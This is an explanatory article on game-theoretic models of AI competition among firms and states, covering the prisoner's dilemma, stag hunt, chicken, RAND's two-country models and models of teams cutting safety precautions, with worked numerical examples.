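# Game-theoretic models of competition among states and firms that use advanced AI

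## What does it mean to treat rivals with advanced AI as players in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. Mathematicians and economists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, and strategists soon applied it to nuclear weapons. Since 2013 researchers have also applied it to advanced AI. The rivals in their models are firms racing for a market, states racing for power, or both. Researchers usually try to explain why rivals who all fear a technology might still hurry to build it.

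In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival firms, soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the subject. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these events and point to an obstacle: a company might decide against holding back because it expects its competitors to carry on regardless. Game theory offers a way to check that reasoning by writing down what each side can do and what it would get, then working out what each has an incentive to do.

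### Actors, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of a set of actors, the strategies open to each, and a rule that gives every actor a payoff for each combination of strategies. An actor, or player, is a state, firm or other body that makes choices. A strategy is a course of action or, in a game with several moves, a full plan for what to do at each point. A payoff is a number that represents how much the actor values an outcome. It need not be money, and an actor can get a high payoff without beating anyone. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defined winning as gaining by one's own standards of value. A state can win in this sense by striking a bargain, or by avoiding a war that would hurt both sides.

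The modeler assumes that each actor picks whatever serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. This is a strong assumption about a government or a company, which is made up of many people with different aims. Schelling accepted that the results might be either a good approximation of reality or a caricature. He kept the assumption because it let him put himself in an adversary's place and work out what a consistent adversary would do.

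Sometimes an actor has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for it whatever the others do, so it doesn't need to guess what they will do. More often the best choice depends on the rival's, and the modeler looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left for the other shop would drink alone. An equilibrium therefore need not be everyone's favorite outcome, and when there are several, the definition doesn't determine which one will occur.

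### Conflict by degrees

In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Schelling treated such pure conflict as a special case that would not arise even in war, except a war of complete extermination. At the opposite extreme, the players win or lose together. He called the broad range of games in between mixed-motive. In these games, each side wants more for itself, but some outcomes are worse for both than others.

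He illustrated the range with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they get off at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, they are in pure conflict. If both win by meeting at any station, their interests coincide. If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, their motives are mixed.

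Pure conflict can be distinguished from a mixed-motive game by plotting each possible outcome as a point, with one actor's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In pure conflict, any change in outcome that helps one actor hurts the other, so all the points fall along a downward slope. In a mixed-motive game, at least one pair of points slopes down and at least one pair slopes up, and both actors prefer the higher point of the upward pair. The idea that rivals can share interests within the same game was less obvious in 1960 than it may seem now. John Strachey, a former British defense minister who was writing a book on arms control, told Schelling that he had always thought conflict and common interest were separable and had never seen that they could be parts of one structure.

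Pure conflict is also mathematically rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for building machines that can cooperate, gives several reasons. When there are three players, two of them can usually gain by working together, if only against the third. Even two players with two choices each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how they rank the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority they share some interest. And if one player can give something up to benefit another, that option can create a common interest that the original game lacked.

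In models of AI rivalry, the shared interest is nearly always in avoiding a disaster that would harm every actor. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing for a dangerous military technology that may cause a disaster affecting them all. Roussel and colleagues call the loss of control over a superintelligent system a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival. The rivals in these models each want to win, but they all have reason to fear what the contest might cause. Only an actor who would rather suffer the disaster than see a rival succeed would lack that reason, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) explicitly excluded that degree of hatred from their model in *Racing to the Precipice*.

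### A harm that falls on the rival

Rivals may risk a disaster they all fear, largely because of what economists call externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit of an actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor does not count. For example, a factory that pollutes a river harms the town downstream. Because the owner weighs only part of the damage, the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to bear all of it.

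Two rival AI firms, A and B, each choose whether to speed up their development or restrain it. Speeding up gains a firm 10 but also raises the chance of a disaster, which adds an expected harm of 6 to each firm. (Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing 600 counts as 6.) If both firms restrain development, each gets 0. If only A speeds up, A gets 10 − 6 = 4 and B gets −6. If both speed up, each gains 10 but suffers the harm from both decisions, so each gets 10 − 6 − 6 = −2. Each cell below gives A's payoff first.

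| | B restrains | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 0 from restraint and 4 from speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets −6 from restraint and −2 from speeding up. Speeding up is better by 4 in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore speed up and end at −2, although both could have had 0. This happens even though neither misjudges the danger, because each firm weighs its gain of 10 against only the 6 of harm it suffers itself, while the total harm is 12. A single owner of both firms would count all 12 and choose restraint.

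The trap depends on the numbers, and one can say exactly how. Write *g* for the gain from speeding up, *h* for the expected harm to the firm itself and *k* for the expected harm to its rival. Speeding up is dominant when *g* > *h*. Both firms end up worse off than under mutual restraint when *g* < *h* + *k*. The trap therefore exists when

*h* < *g* < *h* + *k*,

which here means a gain between 6 and 12. The width of that window is *k*, the externality itself. If speeding up did the rival no harm, no gain of any size could produce the trap. A firm's fear for its own survival removes the temptation only once *h* exceeds *g*.

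### Five games

Labeling the four payoffs with letters makes such situations easier to compare. T is the payoff to an actor that races while its rival restrains itself, and S is the payoff to an actor that restrains itself while its rival races. R is the payoff from mutual restraint, and P is the payoff from mutual racing. In the table above, T = 4, R = 0, P = −2 and S = −6.

When the actors choose once, at the same time, the ranking of these four numbers is enough to find any dominant strategy and any equilibrium in which nobody acts at random. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used such rankings to ask why states with no authority above them cooperate only sometimes. Small changes to the example produce the five rankings that matter most here.

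| Game | Ranking | Change to the example | T, R, P, S | Equilibrium without chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | None | 4, 0, −2, −6 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Racing gains only 5 if the rival restrains itself | −1, 0, −2, −6 | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Two racers together cause each firm 5 more harm | 4, 0, −7, −6 | One races, the other restrains |
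| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Racing gains 13 | 7, 0, 1, −6 | Both race |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Racing gains 5 | −1, 0, −7, −6 | Both restrain |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs, so both inform and serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. The original 10/6/6 example is also a prisoner's dilemma.

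In the stag hunt, a group of hunters surrounds a stag. If all hold their places, they eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Each hunter wants to stay only if the others will, so the outcome depends on trust. In the example of the two firms, let *p* be the probability that the rival races. Restraint then yields −6*p* on average, and racing yields −1 × (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or −1 − *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.2. A firm that thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to race will therefore race too, even though both firms like mutual restraint best. The sizes of the payoffs matter here as well as their order, as they do whenever an actor is unsure what the other will do.

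In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) applies the game to two countries that dispute a piece of territory and must decide whether to mobilize. In one kind of equilibrium, one country mobilizes and the other gives way. If they have no way to settle which of them yields, there is another equilibrium in which each chooses at random. With the numbers in the table, each firm in that equilibrium would race with probability 0.8, and both would race 64% of the time. The Academy adds that a country may find giving way so humiliating that it prefers war. The payoff for yielding to a rival that mobilizes (S) then falls below the payoff when both mobilize (P), and the game becomes a prisoner's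 dilemma.

In deadlock, each side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so both race and there is nothing to negotiate. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. In harmony, restraint is best for each actor whatever the other does, so both show restraint without needing an agreement. Oye's condition for harmony is stricter than the ranking in the table because it also requires each actor to prefer cooperating alone to defecting alone (S > T). His example is the economist who believes that open trade benefits a country even when its partners put up barriers.

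Oye also passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner. Analysts who observe a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realize a common interest. Those who observe cooperation should consider harmony before asking how the parties overcame the temptation to cheat. The warning matters because both sides race in a prisoner's dilemma and in a deadlock, so the two look the same from outside. A binding agreement would help both sides in the dilemma but would be pointless in the deadlock, so an analyst needs evidence beyond the racing itself about how the actors rank the outcomes.

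Statements of preference are one such source, though a weak one, partly because speakers risk little by making remarks at a conference. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Taken literally, his answer ranks R above T, as in a stag hunt. Amodei agreed that a pause on those terms would be better, but he thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A worry about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma better, since there each side would break the agreement even if it were sure the other would keep it.

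### Where the models come from

Game-theoretic models of AI competition draw on two older bodies of work, Cold War strategy and the economics of patent races. Schelling, writing during the first nuclear arms race, turned attention from games like chess to conflicts in which the adversaries also depend on each other. His questions about what makes a threat or a promise believable recur throughout the writing on AI. In the work on patent races, Loury in 1979, and Lee and Wilde in 1980, related market structure to how hard and how fast firms pursue research. In papers from 1985 and 1987, Harris and Vickers let firms watch and respond to each other's progress, and studied how a firm may move early to forestall a rival, leap past it, or become discouraged once it falls behind. Fudenberg, who had worked on such races in 1983, points out with Koh that research in those earlier models does not create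 a danger common to all the firms. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, combined a race with the risk of a shared disaster in a model whose teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

### Prize, weapon or decision-maker

AI can play different roles in a model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, AI is the prize. Teams compete to build it first, and the payoff comes from having built it safely. The prize can also come gradually, as in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

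Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the technology as a weapon, so what a state loses by coming second depends on what the winner can do to it and intends to do. This makes a security dilemma possible, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response.

AI can also choose a player's moves or advise the person who does. The payoffs may then be ordinary, but it is uncertain whether the player responds to them as the theory assumes. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on such situations. In one, a defense minister is negotiating with a rival state over drones that can kill without human confirmation. Mutual limits would keep the two sides at rough parity. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to its limits, and by far the worst is to keep to limits while the rival accelerates, so the outcomes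 are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, advised the minister to accelerate, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 advised limits.

In that scenario AI is both the weapon and the adviser, and real cases may well combine these roles too. But a result about one role need not hold for another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the cognitive work people do, and finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first. That finding may not apply when the prize is a decisive weapon, because firms can share profits but a state that shares such a weapon arms its rival.

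## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The case for racing often rests on a claim that restraint would be a mistake whatever the rival did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, to give its owner a military advantage large enough to disarm even a nuclear power, and thought a lead of months might be enough. He therefore called a safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argued that any government that took the danger seriously would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty, and would fear that the other side was about to do so.

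Aschenbrenner thought that an agreement on AI would be fragile in the same way as an agreement to hold no nuclear warheads at all, because the first side to cheat would gain a huge advantage. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overturned the balance by secretly building more.

He doesn't use the term "prisoner's dilemma", but his argument includes both of its incentives to race. The temptation to break out means racing beats restraint when the rival holds back (T > R). The fear of the rival's breakout means racing beats restraint when the rival races (P > S). Racing is dominant only if both are true. If only the second is true, and both sides like mutual restraint best, the game is a stag hunt. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a country that was sure of its rival's restraint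 would still want to race.

### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025), reduces the question of whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma to a single inequality.

In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. It gets a payoff of *A*, and the other, which can still adopt the technology later, gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives, which covers dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war. The four payoffs are:

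R = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*

T = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*

P = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*

S = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*

T minus R equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. The first term, *G*, is the increase in a country's chance of being first if it accelerates, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If *G* is greater than *c*, a country would accelerate even against a restrained rival, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *G* is less than *c*, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In both cases, P exceeds S by *G*, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, and R exceeds P by *c*.

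Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. A country that accelerates while its rival shows restraint raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, so *G* = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Shared cost *c* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

When *c* is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although both could have had 6. When *c* is 3, a country that is sure its rival will hold back would lose 1.4 by accelerating.

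In practice, a country could seldom be certain that its rival would hold back. Let *y* be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. Accelerating gains it 1.6 whether or not the rival holds back. The cost of 3 counts against accelerating only if the rival holds back, because a rival that is already racing has imposed that cost on both. Restraint is therefore the better choice when 3*y* > 1.6, so each country must be more than about 53% sure that the other will hold back. In general, the required confidence is *G*/*c*. With *c* at 1.7, just inside the range that makes the game a stag hunt, it would be about 94%.

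That result relies on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In the earlier example of two firms, each firm that sped up did additional harm. If a second accelerating country in RAND's model reduced both countries' payoffs by a further 2, P would fall by 2. The game would then be harmony with *c* = 3, because restraint would be best whatever the rival did, and chicken with *c* = 1. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic within their own model, but they list the fixed cost among the assumptions that could change the game.

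### When AGI may be many rounds away

Countries can revise their pace as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. AGI arrives in any given round with a fixed probability *z*, and the game then ends with the payoffs above. Until then the countries earn interim returns from lesser AI systems. Each earns *m* per round if both keep to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone earns *f*. If each has to pick one pace and stick to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

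*z*/(1 − *z*) × (*G* − *c*) < *m* − *f*.

In the dilemma with *c* = 1, the left-hand bracket is 0.6. The per-round return from restraint then has to exceed the return from accelerating alone by only about 0.07 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, compared with 2.4 if the chance is 80%, so ordinary returns matter more the further off AGI seems.

A developer may well earn more before AGI arrives by moving fast, for example by selling better products sooner, and this can work against restraint. With *c* = 3, the single-round game was a stag hunt. But if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, an extra return of only 0.16 per round is enough to tempt a country to accelerate alone. Competition for everyday revenue could then undo restraint that fear of AGI would otherwise support.

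Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other does. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Abraham and colleagues find that this can hold if AGI is unlikely in any one round and the countries get higher returns in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. If the interim returns are zero, the condition for restraint reduces to *c* > *zG*. A country that accelerates first has better odds only until its rival responds, but it incurs the full cost. So even with *c* = 1, where a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival reacts.

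Whether Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout is justified then depends on how much a secret crash program could achieve before anyone noticed. RAND's model probably understates this, because its chance of AGI per round doesn't depend on how fast anyone is going, and a cheat's head start vanishes as soon as the rival begins to race. Restraint would also break down if both sides knew which round would be the last. No later punishment could deter cheating in that round, so nothing would deter cheating in the round before it either. Fudenberg and Koh study the same kind of reciprocal restraint in a model where firms pace their development in continuous time.

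In a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. The paper models the United States and China in a single-round game where cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant strategy is to sabotage the other side. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

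### How likely would a disaster have to be?

RAND's *c* combines the probability and severity of a disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates them. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one side builds it, that side wins the race, and if both do, each has an even chance of winning. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose *D*. Otherwise, the winner gains *W* and the other side loses *W*.

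The payoffs are then R = 0, T = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, P = −*qD* and S = −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. A side would build against a restrained rival only if T is above 0, so the dividing line is where (1 − *q*)*W* = *qD*, which gives

*q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

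*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, and answers, an argument by the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it would be the same act, and that a country that held back could not retaliate after losing. He concludes that deterrence would work only for someone who put the probability of disaster well above 50%. Under the post's formula, the threshold is 50% only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a ratio the post calls conservative, the threshold falls to 10%. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

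The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because T and R both describe cases in which the rival doesn't build. But this matters when a country is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose that *D* is nine times *W*, *q* is 20% (twice the threshold), and defeat is a loss of *W*. A country should then hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If officials saw defeat as being as bad as the disaster itself, they would need to be 80% sure. If *q* were 11%, just over the threshold, they would need to be 90% sure even if defeat were a loss of only *W*. So a treaty that is possible in this model can still be very hard to trust.

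Some officials may fear losing the AI race enough to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War attitude of "better dead than Red" could return.

The ratio of *D* to *W* is also debatable. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the benefit of winning could be as large as the harm from disaster, if the winner could use the resources of the wider universe to promote its own values. The reader added that a leader who expected to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live more or less forever. If *W* equals *D*, the threshold is Ash's 50%, and if *W* is nine times *D*, it is 90%.

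### When one country is ahead

Roussel and colleagues give one side a head start, unlike the two models above, and find situations in which the leader pauses while the follower races. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. Loss of control harms each side by *C*, which can be larger than 1. A country that races runs a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, while a country that pauses runs none. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, who races, and how uncertain the technology is.

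In one case, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale) and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If both countries make the same choice, the leader has an 88% chance of winning. Racing against a paused rival would raise that to 97%, a gain of 9 percentage points. For the follower, racing against a paused leader raises the chance of winning from 12% to 38%, a gain of 26 points. The follower therefore gains much more from racing and will risk disaster at values of *C* that make the leader pause. Putting these numbers into the paper's formulas gives the following equilibria.

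| Cost of losing control, *C* | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.59 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.59 to 3.56 | Both race, or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.56 to 8.86 | Both race, or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call mutual racing Preemption, the case with two equilibria Trust, the lopsided case Subversion, and mutual pausing Safe Harmony. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but also covers other games. For example, with a gap of 0.2 and *C* below 1.35, the leader would pause if the follower did, and races only because the follower will race regardless.

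A smaller prize shrinks the range in which both countries must race. When the countries are level, cutting the prize *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.59 to about 0.81. Raising the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.76, because a burst of speed then has less effect on who wins.

These thresholds depend partly on the model's generous definition of a pause. A country that pauses is perfectly safe while it does so and can still win, so a pause here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. If some danger remained during a pause, *C* would have to be higher before either country chose one.

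Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race partly so that it could later use some of its lead to work on safety. He thought a two-year lead would allow this but a two-month lead would not. He also thought the United States could offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The model's lopsided case partly supports him, because a country well ahead is more willing to pause. But over a wide range of costs, the follower uses the pause to catch up. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan requires China not to attack before the United States succeeds, and then to give in to American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires the US government to care enough about safety to use its lead for it, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

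### What each side believes about the other

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. Rivals might go to war to stop the project, and the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government. If winning is that dangerous, a state would rather nobody raced, and the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast isn't clearly good for an actor even on selfish grounds.

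But if the advantage is decisive, the prize is also bigger. In RAND's example, raising *A* from 10 to 30 raises *G* from 1.6 to 5.6, so a shared loss of 3 would no longer make restraint stable. The argument works only if the danger grows by more than the prize does.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. (This reading assumes that their table lists the column player's payoff first, since it doesn't match their text otherwise.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a country that is just 11% sure its rival will also hold back, so they think that even far from perfect verification could be enough. But another of their examples favors racing. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back,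 it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would go ahead unless it were at least 90% sure that China would hold back. The required confidence differs because the payoffs in the table make mutual restraint five times as good as racing alone, whereas the second example treats building superintelligence and keeping control of it as no worse than restraint.

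Even if the game is a stag hunt, the countries may still race. With RAND's cost of 3, both do better under mutual restraint, but a country's payoff falls from 3 to 1.4 if it slows down alone. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first, so each would launch an unfinished system to forestall the other. This explains well why a race is hard to leave once it has begun, but it doesn't show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because the same fear, P > S, is also part of a stag hunt.

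Beliefs about whether China is racing toward superintelligence therefore matter a great deal, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that China doesn't talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. The United States has not consistently acted like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Public behavior is weak evidence of a program that a government would have reason to hide. But in a stag hunt, mistakenly believing that the other side is racing can lead it to race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could have this effect on China.

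### What brings the dilemma back

All the models above give a prisoner's dilemma if the actors think the danger is small enough or the prize large enough. The thresholds differ between models, but people's estimates of the danger differ far more.

One government that thinks the risk is low may also be enough to start a race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk in the same way. If one instead puts the shared cost at 1 and the other at 3, with the prize unchanged, the first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows the first's estimate it will accelerate too, since that gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 1.4. Evidence that convinces only one side of the danger therefore won't stop the race. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they point to open letters, polls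 and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether either superpower's estimate is high enough that it would hold back if the other did.

A government might also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. If it thinks faster progress in medicine or the economy is worth more than the added danger, the *net* cost of acceleration is negative. In RAND's example, a net cost between −1.6 and 0 gives the ranking T > P > R > S, which is deadlock. Abraham and colleagues dismiss negative costs as implausible, but their *c* includes only harm. The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also produces deadlock if losing is less bad than winning is good, as it might be between rivals who share many values. If losing means a loss of *W*/2 and disaster still means a loss of 9*W*, both sides prefer mutual racing to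 mutual restraint whenever the probability of disaster is below about 2.7%.

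## Why would rivals cut safety when a disaster would hit them all?

Most of the models above give each side two options, to race or to hold back. But a developer can also skip a little testing, and then a little more. Armstrong and colleagues built a model around this gradual choice in a 2016 paper in *AI & Society*.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to *μ* with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as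 its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough to put the weakest team ahead of the strongest careful one when *μ* is 0.5, but seldom changes the winner when *μ* is 10.

As a group, the teams gain nothing by cutting safety. The most capable team would win whether they all chose complete safety or all cut safety by the same amount, but only the cuts would create a risk of disaster.

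### What a small cut gains and costs

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Without that knowledge, all the teams face the same problem and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.

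Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, whatever the number of teams. Winning gives it *s* on average, while a rival's win would have given it *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth *se*. The cut also has a cost. In the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

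*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety and there is no risk.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 gains about 0.0067 in expected payoff from its better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the added danger, so it makes the cut. Winning is worth less as safety falls, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 0.75, where the risk of disaster is 25%. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375.

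Teams cut safety even though they all fear the disaster, because a cut mostly changes who runs the risk. When a team takes a win from an equally careless rival, the chance of disaster in that case stays the same, so the cut adds danger only to the races the team would have won anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an extreme case, a race already under way in which the cost of a disaster appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting. Making the disaster worse therefore does not deter any player from deploying.

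In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the cancellation is only partial, so a worse disaster does make teams more careful. It does so by lowering *e*, the ratio of the loss from a rival's success to the loss from a disaster. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as defeat, *e* is 0.1. A low *e* already covers cases where the harm of a disaster exceeds the benefit of winning, although Roussel and colleagues present their model as a departure from this one because it allows for such cases. In a winner-takes-all race, a disaster harm of *C* = 9 in their model describes the same preferences as *e* = 0.1.

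### Why knowing more can make teams less careful

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, safety is half of capability. A team with a capability of 0.3 has only a one-in-five chance of winning when *μ* is 1.5. Extra risk seldom costs it anything, so it sets its safety at just 0.15. The strongest possible team chooses 0.75, as every team did in ignorance. It can't afford to be more careful, because the weaker teams' cuts have brought their scores closer to its own. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

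If everyone knows every capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. To win, the second team would have to set its safety below the leader's safety, *s*, by slightly more than Δ. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Two level teams therefore take no precautions. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, the leader is safer than it would be if no team knew any capability only when its margin exceeds 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time. The risk of disaster is about 52%.

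Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk is

1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

if *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise. When all capabilities are public and *μ* is at least *e*, it is

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ).

| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
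|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0% | 18% | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

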